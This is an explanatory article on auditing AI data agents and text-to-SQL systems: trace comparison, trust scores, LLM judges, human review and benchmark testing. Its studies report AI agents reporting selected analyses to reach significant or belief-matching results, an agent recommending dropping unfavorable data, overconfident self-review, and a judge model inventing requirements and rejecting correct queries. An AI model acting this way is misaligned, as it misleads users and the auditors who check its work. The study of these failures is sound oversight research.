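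To compare two runs, they reduced each one to a sequence of events, such as choosing an agent or calling a tool, without the wording or the full output. The distance between two sequences is:

```
distance = edits needed to turn one sequence into the other
           ÷ length of the longer sequence
```

An edit adds, removes or replaces one event. A distance of 0 means the steps are identical. The average distance between repeated clean runs was only 0.05, so most of the larger differences probably came from the damage.

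| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Different steps** | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| **Similar steps** | 4.5% | 15.3% |

In 40.3% of the pairs, the agents took a detour but recovered, meaning only that they reached the same outcome as the clean run. With one damaged spreadsheet, for example, the run grew from three steps to nine but ended with the same answer. The paper describes these answers as correct, but the clean run's answer could be wrong too.

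The 15.3% are more worrying for an auditor. In one of these cases, a watermark on an image made the agents leave out some of the fractions they were supposed to list, although they called the same tools in the same order. Something similar could happen with the manager's data if a faulty tool swapped the amounts of P3 and P4. The agent would run the same query but get 220 for North and 100 for South. The sequence of events would be identical, so an auditor could detect the problem only from the values.

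The number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in a run wasn't a reliable warning either. Runs with similar steps but a different answer typically used no more tokens than the clean runs, while runs that took a detour and recovered used about 1.5 times as many. A system that stops unusually long runs would therefore cut off some successful recoveries and miss many of the errors. Mazhar and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentages depend on this particular team of agents.

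### When several analyses are defensible

Sometimes reruns disagree because more than one analysis is reasonable. Suppose payment P4 is for a yearly subscription. The manager's question doesn't specify a period or a method of accounting, so an analyst could choose any of these:

| Choice | North | South | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count payments when they arrive | 150 | 240 | South |
| Cap unusually large payments at 200 | 150 | 200 | South |
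| Count a quarter of the yearly subscription | 150 | 60 | North |
| Use only September, the latest month | 100 | 0 | North |

Statistical studies involve further choices, such as which characteristics to hold constant as control variables. A comparison of regions, for example, might control for the size of each customer's business.

In their pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock fund and six hypotheses to test. One was about whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Agents that made the same choice got almost identical results.

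The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. Although 42% changed how they measured something, their estimates remained just as spread out. When they saw the five top-rated reports, many estimates moved much closer together, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence, which also matters for systems that choose an answer by voting across several queries. In early trials without isolation, agents found and copied each other's output files.

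For the ten published papers, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices and another remove the invalid ones, and then a program ran 1,755 combinations. A combination supported a paper's conclusion if its result had the same direction as the paper's and was statistically significant. No combination did so for two of the papers, and only a minority did for most of the others, though the direction usually stayed the same. This cost between $28 and $96 per paper. The percentage of combinations that support a conclusion shouldn't be read as the probability that it is true, because the percentage depends on which choices the agent listed and counts near-identical combinations separately.

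Prompts can bias an agent's conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including one about whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, while others told the agent to search for supporting results by any means. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. Excluding the third of analyses that an AI auditor rejected reduced the effect of the prompts but didn't remove it. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

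### Why abandoned attempts belong in the record

An agent can try all four versions of the manager's analysis in a minute and report only one of the two that put South first. The reported query would be valid and would give the same result when rerun. Without a record of the other three attempts, the auditor couldn't tell that the answer depended on which version the agent chose.

This can happen without any instruction to cheat. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

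In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew from round to round as they tried different approaches, and widened again when they chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When two agents got almost the same small negative estimate, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both explanations sound sensible, so the auditor needs to know the result of each abandoned attempt as well as the stated reason for abandoning it.

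Reviewing the reported analyses didn't expose the selection. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160, and at least two of three human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. The abandoned attempts were much more informative. Of the 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate and most of the rest gave a positive one.

Miao and colleagues use this collection to measure how unusual a reported result is:

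```
m = 2 × the smaller of:
      share of analyses with a result ≤ the reported one
      share of analyses with a result ≥ the reported one
```

The m-value is near 1 for a result in the middle of the collection and near 0 for a result at either end. One human team's strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03. A value this low is a reason for a reviewer to ask why the team chose its analysis, but it doesn't make the result wrong, since an unusual analysis can be the best one. The value also depends on which models and prompts generated the collection.

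Bertran and colleagues found a modest effect when their prompts merely described a hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Miao's agents may have drifted further because each had to try 100 analyses and so had more to choose from.

Selection can also produce findings from pure noise. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a test chosen in advance should produce a false finding at most 5% of the time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four agents for one compelling finding in simulated data with no effects. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

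Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. This didn't solve the problem, because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues instead run the agent again on many random parts of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis:

```
λ = how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favorable
    ÷ how often it picks the analysis overall

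corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value
```

If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The correction requires many runs of the agent, and it doesn't account for someone changing the prompt until the result looks good.

Companies already face that kind of pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing data from unfavorable days. A user can also ask for another metric or time window and get an answer in seconds.

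Agents sometimes report unflattering results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read all the model calls and code behind two AI-written papers. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had dropped attractive claims in favor of negative results. The researchers could establish this only because they had the complete record.

The final report is a poor substitute for that record. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared code with written reports for 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones of the soccer data. About 7–9% of the decisions in the code were missing from the reports. Few readers would think to ask how an analysis calculated its standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, but among the AI analyses this choice had the largest effect on whether the report supported the hypothesis.

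An auditor reading a data agent's abandoned attempts can ignore those that failed because of a misspelled column and focus on those that returned a plausible answer before the agent tried something else. The agent should mention in its answer any reasonable alternative that changes the conclusion. The answer to the manager could read: "South had the highest revenue per customer, at 240, counting payments when they arrived. If the yearly subscription is spread over the year, North comes first."

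Even a complete record contains only what the agent tried. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot fitted a straight-line trend, possibly because of how the instructions were worded, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study used relative changes. A model from another company may not try the missing methods either, but it can make different choices. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

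## Reviewing a trace when no reference answer exists

Unlike a benchmark, a company has no reference query for the manager's question. After the checks on execution, data and program, it still has to decide whether to show the manager "South, 240", withhold the answer or pass it to a person. It can base that decision on a statistical score, a second language model or a human reviewer.

### Setting a trust threshold

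Suppose the company's software gives every answer a trust score between 0 and 1. To test the score, an analyst works out the correct answers to ten past questions by hand:

| Trust score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

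The system shows an answer only if the answer's score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions for which the system shows an answer, and risk is the share of the answers shown that are wrong.

| Threshold | Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 7 | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| none | 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

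Ten questions are far too few to set a real threshold. The company should also measure the risk on questions it didn't use to choose the threshold, because a threshold can look good by chance.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. The five highest scores average 0.90, but only 80% of those answers are right. The five lowest average 0.50, and 40% of those answers are right. The average score is 0.10 too high in both groups, so the expected calibration error, which is the average size of this gap, is 0.10.

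Calibration matters if the company wants to derive the threshold from costs. Suppose a human check costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $50 on average. If an answer has probability p of being right, showing it unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50, which is less than $5 when p is above 0.90. But a score of 0.90 here means a probability of only about 0.80, so a company that used 0.90 as its score threshold would show too many answers unchecked. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the checker never makes a mistake.

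A poorly calibrated score can still rank answers well. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### Which signals predict a correct query

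In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) compared possible trust scores on 800 questions from the BIRD benchmark. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the one it produced most often. Only 45.1% of the scored queries returned the same result as the reference query.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
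| The question resembles the names of the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Share of the eight queries with the same result | 0.613 |
| Share with the same structure | 0.619 |
| The model's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| Share with the same text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

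Successful execution predicted whether a query was correct no better than chance, because wrong queries often ran and returned rows too. An empty result is worth investigating, as SQLens's signals showed, but a normal-looking result is no reason to trust the query.

The judge models saw the question, the benchmark's notes on it, the schema and the query, but not the result. They probably did better because they could compare the calculation with the question. GPT-4o-mini often found the right tables, and its accuracy hardly depended on the number of joins. But it was right on only 28% of questions that needed arithmetic, such as a ratio, and 29% of questions that needed grouping. The manager's question needs both. GPT-4o judged queries for arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.813, but reached only 0.609 on questions that needed grouping, below the 0.651 for agreement on the query's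 text.

The two strongest judges made different mistakes, so combining their scores helped. After Richardson fitted the combined score to questions with known answers, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o's raw score and 0.21 for Claude's.

Coverage was still low. With a threshold on a score based on all the signals, chosen to keep the share of wrong answers below 30%, the system answered 27% of new questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. With a target of 20%, it answered 9%, and 14% were wrong. Text agreement alone couldn't meet even a 40% target. Much of this is because the old model that wrote the queries was wrong more than half the time. A current model would be much more accurate, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries from the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC fell to 0.677.

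Asking GPT-4o-mini to review its own queries was not a good substitute. Its revisions raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet it reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries.

A company that has past questions with known answers can train its own classifier. In Richardson's tests, trained classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but about 0.66 on new ones. With a 20% risk target on familiar databases, a simple classifier answered 21% of questions and the GPT-4o judge answered 9%.

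### TraceSQL: a score with reasons

A bare score doesn't tell a reviewer which part of the query to look at. Shukla, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, describe a classifier that works from 67 named features in five families:

| Family | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 10 | Is the requested measure clear? |
| Question planning | 5 | Does the query support the grouping that the question needs? |
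| Pair analysis | 32 | Does the database support the join keys? |
| SQL structure | 10 | Does the query use DISTINCT? |
| Intent alignment | 10 | Does the query apply the requested filters? |

A parser extracts the SQL-structure features, and language models supply the evidence for the rest. The system keeps the explanation for each feature. If the agent had left out the trial exclusion, the filter feature should fail, and its explanation would show the reviewer the missing condition.

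The classifier is made up of seven small decision trees with at most six end points each. It estimates the probability that a query is correct and accepts the query if that probability is at least 0.5. Shukla and colleagues trained it on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong queries, then tested it on 1,521 queries for 11 other databases. They compared it with GradeSQL-7B, a language model trained to score queries.

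| Reviewer | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceSQL | 62.5% | 66.5% | 0.645 |
| GradeSQL-7B | 57.5% | 61.9% | 0.583 |
| Accept every query | 57.3% | 72.9% | 0.500 |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the results for the individual databases, which imply that 872 of the 1,521 queries were correct. Accepting every query would have been almost as accurate as GradeSQL-7B, with a higher F1 score than either classifier. TraceSQL accepted 831 queries (55%), and 32% of those were wrong, compared with 43% if every query had been accepted without review. In a separate test, TraceSQL accepted only 60% of the benchmark's own reference queries.

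The classifier's reasons also need careful reading, because three of the most influential features were whether the query used DISTINCT, LIMIT or an aggregate. These features don't measure whether the query fits the question, so the classifier may partly have learned which kinds of queries tend to be wrong. The manager's query needs DISTINCT, so a low score caused by that feature would give a reviewer little help in judging it. Although the classifier is tiny, its features depend on several calls to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so it probably costs more to run than one simple judge.

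*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) proposes a simpler score that combines a model's verdict, its confidence and how well the query's filters match the question.

### When several queries agree

The agreement signals in Richardson's study are a form of voting. The agent writes several queries for the same question, and the share whose results agree is the trust score. Suppose the agent writes eight queries for the manager's question. Six return South with 240, and two omit the trial filter and return North. The vote picks South with a score of 0.75, so the occasional mistake doesn't change the answer.

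Voting fails when the queries share a misreading. If all eight compare total revenue, they all return North with 300, and the wrong answer gets a perfect score. The same model generates all eight queries from the same wording, so their results are not independent. Richardson found that text agreement was a weaker signal for simple queries than for complex ones, because the model often repeated the same mistake in every sample. For questions that needed a nested query, the samples disagreed more visibly, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.804.

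Using models from different companies helps, but the models can still misread a question in the same way. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a system that creates test questions about a telecom company's customers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write a query, and the system accepts a question if at least two results match. If no two match, the models debate. From a hand-checked random sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 9% of the accepted queries didn't answer their questions faithfully.

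Different queries can also return matching results, as when an inner join and a left join happen to agree on the current data. A reviewer should therefore compare the queries' filters, joins and measures as well as their results.

### A judge that invented requirements

In the same system, GPT-4o-mini was the final judge. It received the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. The system's output feeds an internal tool with about 30 daily users. Analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting sensible queries.

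To investigate, two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. They considered 192 faithful to the question, but the judge had rejected 148 of those (77%). Its agreement with the researchers was 0.04 on Cohen's kappa, barely above chance. On 200 randomly chosen queries, kappa was 0.42, closer to its normal performance but still poor.

Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false alarms to one mistake, though a second set of labels, from GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with theirs. One column contained the grades A to E and the code z, where E validly meant "other" and z "not provided". When the judge saw E, z or an empty value in the result, it often rejected the query for including "invalid grades", although the question hadn't asked to exclude any grades.

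A judge could do the same with the manager's question. If it saw one customer with the account type "legacy" in an intermediate table, it might require the query to exclude legacy accounts, even though the manager asked to exclude only trials.

Removing the result rows from the judge's prompt fixed 93 of the 98 cases. Kappa rose to 0.37, and the share of correct queries that the judge rejected fell from 77% to 7%. However, the share of wrong queries that it accepted rose from 14% to 60%. The new prompt stopped the judge from inventing this requirement but didn't make the judge good at finding errors. Three other prompts also made the judge accept more wrong queries.

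Replacing the model worked much better:

| Judge | Kappa, mostly flagged queries | Kappa, random queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The company now runs Qwen, an open-weight model, on its own hardware for routine work. The data can't show whether Qwen or Opus is the better judge, but Qwen costs about one three-hundredth as much.

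Adding judges helps only if each one is good. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them. Rejecting a query only when both models rejected it gave a kappa of 0.57, lower than GPT-5.4-mini's alone.

For important work, the company uses the three stronger judges and sends a query to a person when the judges disagree. They agreed on 89.7% of the 234 queries, and their kappa on those queries was 0.79. Most of this improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases, since a majority vote on all 234 queries gave a kappa of 0.73.

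The two studies differ on whether a judge needs to see the schema. In Richardson's tests, showing GPT-4o-mini the schema along with the question and the query made no difference, while adding the notes on the question helped. When Liu and colleagues removed the schema from GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, kappa fell by 0.20. Their table stores true and false as text and records data usage in bytes, and a judge would have trouble guessing either from the question.

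A builder should test a judge on hand-labelled queries from the company's own database, and retest it whenever the schema or the model changes. Opus rejected 1.6% of the correct queries in the telecom data, but 7.5% of those on a financial database from BIRD.

### What people check and what they miss

People miss many of these errors too, although companies often treat human review as the safe fallback. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people who analyze data at a software company check the work of OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. One was supposed to count the distinct products that customers had bought in November and later returned, but it added up the quantities instead. Another listed the top-rated Nivea products but missed the brand "Nivea Men".

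The participants usually began with the procedure, reading the explanation and the code. When something looked wrong, they often turned to the data, and they used the original, intermediate and final tables about equally. Quick checks could be effective. One participant checked whether percentages added up to 100, and another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood movies.

Reading the procedure also misled some of them. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out the expected result, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched. A reviewer can avoid this by setting expectations before reading the agent's reasoning. For the manager's question, the reviewer might expect the answer to cover three customers with paid accounts and 540 in payments. A query that included the trial account would then stand out.

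Knowing SQL isn't enough to prevent mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions. Half wrote the queries themselves, and half used a tool based on GPT-4o that let them read and edit its SQL. Those with the tool were about 31% faster per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. The 18-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and it shrinks to 14 points without one person whose tool kept timing out.

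Of the 65 wrong answers from the group with the tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21. People's positive remarks while working didn't reliably predict a correct answer, so a reviewer's satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is right.

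People may also spend little time checking. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people tried to repair difficult queries, usually with ChatGPT's help. They completed 37 of 59 attempts, and 24 of the 37 solutions were correct. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding a task and its query but only 1.3 minutes verifying a solution. Most traced the query clause by clause or ran it. Only five looked at intermediate results while verifying, and three compared individual rows with the requirements. Two said they would have built a small test database if time had allowed.

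A person working with a strong model isn't necessarily a better reviewer than the model alone. GPT-5.4 on its own repaired the same queries with 90–100% accuracy, but the participants often gave ChatGPT too little information to reach that accuracy. More than half of their prompts about SQL included neither the task's requirements nor the schema, in some cases because they wanted only a hint.

People are most useful when they know something that isn't in the trace. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which the human detected only 12% to 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Similarly, a sales manager might know that South's only paid account is a new customer and that its payment of 240 is unusual.

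### Displays that help a reviewer

A complete trace can be too long to read, but a summary may leave out the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In later tests, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable".

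Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a specification summary. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like an execution contract. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. They were also more confident when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so small improvements in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

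Linking each figure to its calculation looks more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for analyzing website visits. When a user points at a figure, a panel explains in plain language the filters, steps and intermediate results behind it. The researchers compared these links with program code and with no explanation in two experiments, each with 90 participants. Participants rated correct claims as more accurate with the links than with no explanation. When the researchers planted errors such as a missing filter, participants rated the wrong claims as less accurate with the links than with code or no explanation.

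Letting users correct the query also seems to help. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study of SQLucid, a system that highlights the data behind each step of an explanation and lets users edit the steps. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two other systems. But in another study Ipeirotis and Zheng describe, several interactive displays were no better overall than letting people edit the SQL directly.

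Specialists may want to inspect the data in their own tools. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own tissue images. The agent returned static plots, and four of the biologists opened their usual image viewer to check the actual cells. A data agent should likewise let a reviewer open its intermediate tables in a spreadsheet.

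For the manager's question, a reviewer could start with a display like this one:

| Region | Customers counted | Payments counted | Revenue | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 3 | P4 | 240 | 240 |
| North | 1, 2 | P1, P2, P3 | 300 | 150 |

Above it, the software could print the filter as it ran, "account type is not trial", and the assumption that payments count regardless of date.

### Comparing cost and remaining errors

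| Reviewer | Cost | Errors that often remain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among queries | With eight samples, about eight times the cost of writing one query | Misreadings that all the queries share |
| Judge model | $0.10 to $30 per 1,000 queries in the telecom audit | Mistakes in grouping, and unwritten company definitions |
| Person | Roughly $160 to $1,800 per 1,000 queries | Plausible results from queries that run normally, and small slips in a process that looks reasonable |

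The cost range for human review is a rough estimate. Liu and colleagues budget $15 to $30 to review about 95 queries, or $160 to $320 per 1,000, but their stated assumptions of three queries a minute at $10 to $20 an hour would give a third of that. Twenty seconds is enough to reject an obvious mistake, but Sullivan's participants needed 5.5 minutes just to understand a difficult query. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $1,800 per 1,000 difficult queries.

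False alarms add to the review work because someone has to look at each one. If a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and the agent gives 950 correct answers out of 1,000, a person has to review about 48 correct answers along with the real errors.

It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checks first, then use one or more strong judges, and send disagreements to someone who knows the business. If nobody is available, the system can withhold the answer and state which check failed. A wrong query that every judge accepts would never reach a person, so the company should also have someone review a random sample of the accepted answers. The sample needs to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 accepted answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

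The software should add each score, verdict and human decision to the trace, with the reason for the decision. The company can use human-checked answers to recalibrate the scores and adjust the threshold. It should rely on the random sample for this, because the answers that judges send to a person are harder than average.

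## Measuring how often correct answers rest on wrong programs

Before relying on an agent, a company can test it on questions with known answers. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the agent's query returns the same result on a test database as a reference query. A person writes the reference query, also called the gold query, as the correct answer. Because the score depends only on results, an agent can get credit for a query that would return wrong results on other data.

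### How a wrong query passes

Suppose the reference query is the correct query for the manager's question, with `LIMIT 1` added so that it returns only the top region. The agent also excludes trial accounts, but it averages over payments instead of customers:

```sql
SELECT c.region, AVG(p.amount) AS revenue_per_customer
FROM customers AS c
JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial'
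GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY revenue_per_customer DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

South's only paid account made a single payment, so both calculations give 240. If customer 3 pays the same 240 in four instalments of 60, the results differ:

| Data | Reference query | Agent's query |
|---|---|---|
| The original five payments | South, 240 | South, 240 |
| Customer 3 pays four instalments of 60 | South, 240 | North, 100 |

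A benchmark that contained only the original payments would count the agent's query as correct.

In *SPOTIT*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) write the usual test as a formula, where P is the agent's query, Q the reference query and D the test database:

```
EX(P, Q, D) = 1   if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows
              0   otherwise
```

Execution accuracy is the average of EX over all questions. This version of the test compares results as sets, which have no order and no repeated rows, so it can pass two other kinds of wrong query. If the manager asked for a list of North's payments, a query that returned 100 once would pass even if the reference query returned it three times. If the manager asked for a ranking of both regions, a query that sorted them in the wrong order would also pass.

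A stricter comparison would reject some good queries. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) gives the example "What ages do people have?" A reasonable query might list each age once, list one age per person, or count the people of each age, and it might or might not include missing ages. A benchmark with one reference query per question must mark most of these wrong or relax the comparison for every question. In the manager's case, an agent that returned only "South" would fail because the reference query also returns 240, even though the manager asked only for the region.

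### Testing on many databases

An early remedy was to compare the generated and reference queries on several databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built sets of databases for this purpose, called test suites, for Spider, then the leading benchmark. They first made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing > with >=, changing a number by one or dropping a condition. This produced an average of 94 "neighbor" queries per question, most of them wrong.

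They then generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables and kept only those that separated the reference query from a neighbor that no earlier database had separated. The remaining databases, an average of 42 per question, together separated more than 99% of the neighbors from the reference queries, compared with 95% for Spider's original databases. The idea is that data varied enough to expose these small changes will probably expose an agent's mistakes too.

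The researchers applied the suites to 21 systems. Testing on the original database alone wrongly accepted queries for 6.5% of the questions on average, and for 9.0% for the system with the highest rate. On the hardest questions, the average was 11.0%.

Random data can miss rare cases. One reference query counted the dogs younger than the average age, and a neighbor used "younger than or equal to". The two queries return different counts only if some dog is exactly the average age, which almost never happened in the random databases. Random data can also describe impossible events. In a table of basketball results, a random row might record that team A won with the lower score. A query that compares the scores would then disagree with one that reads the winner column, although both are correct for real games.

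### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Klopfenstein and colleagues search directly for a database on which two queries return different results. The queries are equivalent if no such database exists. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of SQL queries, so their tool, SpotIt, checks bounded equivalence, which means that the queries agree on every database with at most K rows per table.

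They explain the method with two small queries:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1   -- query 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2   -- query 2
```

For K = 1, the table R has a single row with an unknown number x as its id. Each query can return at most one row, which the tool calls a for query 1 and b for query 2. Del(a) means that row a doesn't exist because the filter removed it. The tool turns the queries into conditions:

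```
Query 1:     (x > 1 → a = x and not Del(a))  and  (x ≤ 1 → Del(a))
Query 2:     (x > 2 → b = x and not Del(b))  and  (x ≤ 2 → Del(b))
Difference:  a ≠ b
```

The three lines then go to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It finds that x = 2 satisfies all three. With that value, query 1 returns a row and query 2 returns none, so the queries aren't equivalent.

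For a real question, SpotIt starts with one row per table. If the solver proves that no database of that size makes the two queries return different results, SpotIt allows two rows, and so on up to five. When the solver finds such a database, SpotIt checks it by running both queries in an ordinary database system, because the solver's conditions don't capture every detail of SQL. For example, the solver and the database system may order missing values differently. If the search runs out of time or meets a feature it doesn't support, such as a RANK function, the agent's query stays marked correct.

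For the manager's question, the search would succeed with at most one row per table. Given one paid account in South and no payments, the reference query returns South with 0 and the agent's query returns nothing. This difference is real, but it comes from the type of join, not from the wrong average. If the builder rules out customers without payments, the smallest example has one customer with two payments. If each payment is 60, the reference query returns 120 and the agent's returns 60.

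Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten systems on the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. SpotIt could encode between 93.6% and 97.1% of the query pairs that had passed the ordinary test, and it took less than four seconds on average to find a separating database. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. When the researchers also tested each system on the databases found for the other nine, the drop was between 10.2 and 14.3 points. The paper's introduction gives 11.3% to 14.2%, which doesn't quite match its results table.

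Put another way, 15% to 21% of the queries that the ordinary test had accepted differed from the reference query on some small database.

### Which differences matter

Some of these databases could never occur in practice. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses software to derive rules from the benchmark's own data, for example that a column is never empty or contains only certain values. A language model then discards or loosens rules that seem to be accidents of the data. In this study, accuracy fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points with the remaining rules and by 8.7 to 12.5 points without them.

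| System | Ordinary test | SpotIt, any small database | SpotIt+, realistic small database |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% (1st) | 57.8% (4th) | 63.4% (2nd) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.1% (1st) | 63.6% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.0% (6th) | 60.6% (5th) |

The rules themselves can hide errors. One question asked about districts with an average income above 8,000 but no more than 9,000. The reference query used BETWEEN, which includes 8,000, and the system's query correctly excluded it. Incomes in the benchmark's data started at 8,110, so both queries returned the same result. A search limited to the range in that data would never have tried 8,000, but the language model loosened the range and the solver found the difference.

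Whether a difference between two queries matters can depend on one fact about the data. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares a query that counts school names with one that counts school codes. The queries return different counts if a school has no name, because COUNT skips missing values. If every school is guaranteed to have a name, either query will work.

The solver needs a reference query to search against. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) instead had language models write small test databases from the question and the list of tables, without seeing the reference query. The reference query was used only for scoring, and an answer had to match it on both the original database and the new one. On the original databases alone, GPT 5.4 matched the reference on 54 of 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider. It still matched on 35 of those 54 when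 the new databases were added. Stronger models than those in the SpotIt tests can therefore lose many accepted answers too. But the reference query returned no rows on a fifth of the new databases, and some of the lost answers may be due to errors in the reference queries.

### The CAIT experiment

Dutta and Moharir looked for wrong programs by inspecting the queries instead of changing the data. They define the CAIT rate, short for Correct Answer / Invalid Trace:

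```
CAIT rate = correct answers whose traces fail an integrity check
            ÷ all correct answers
```

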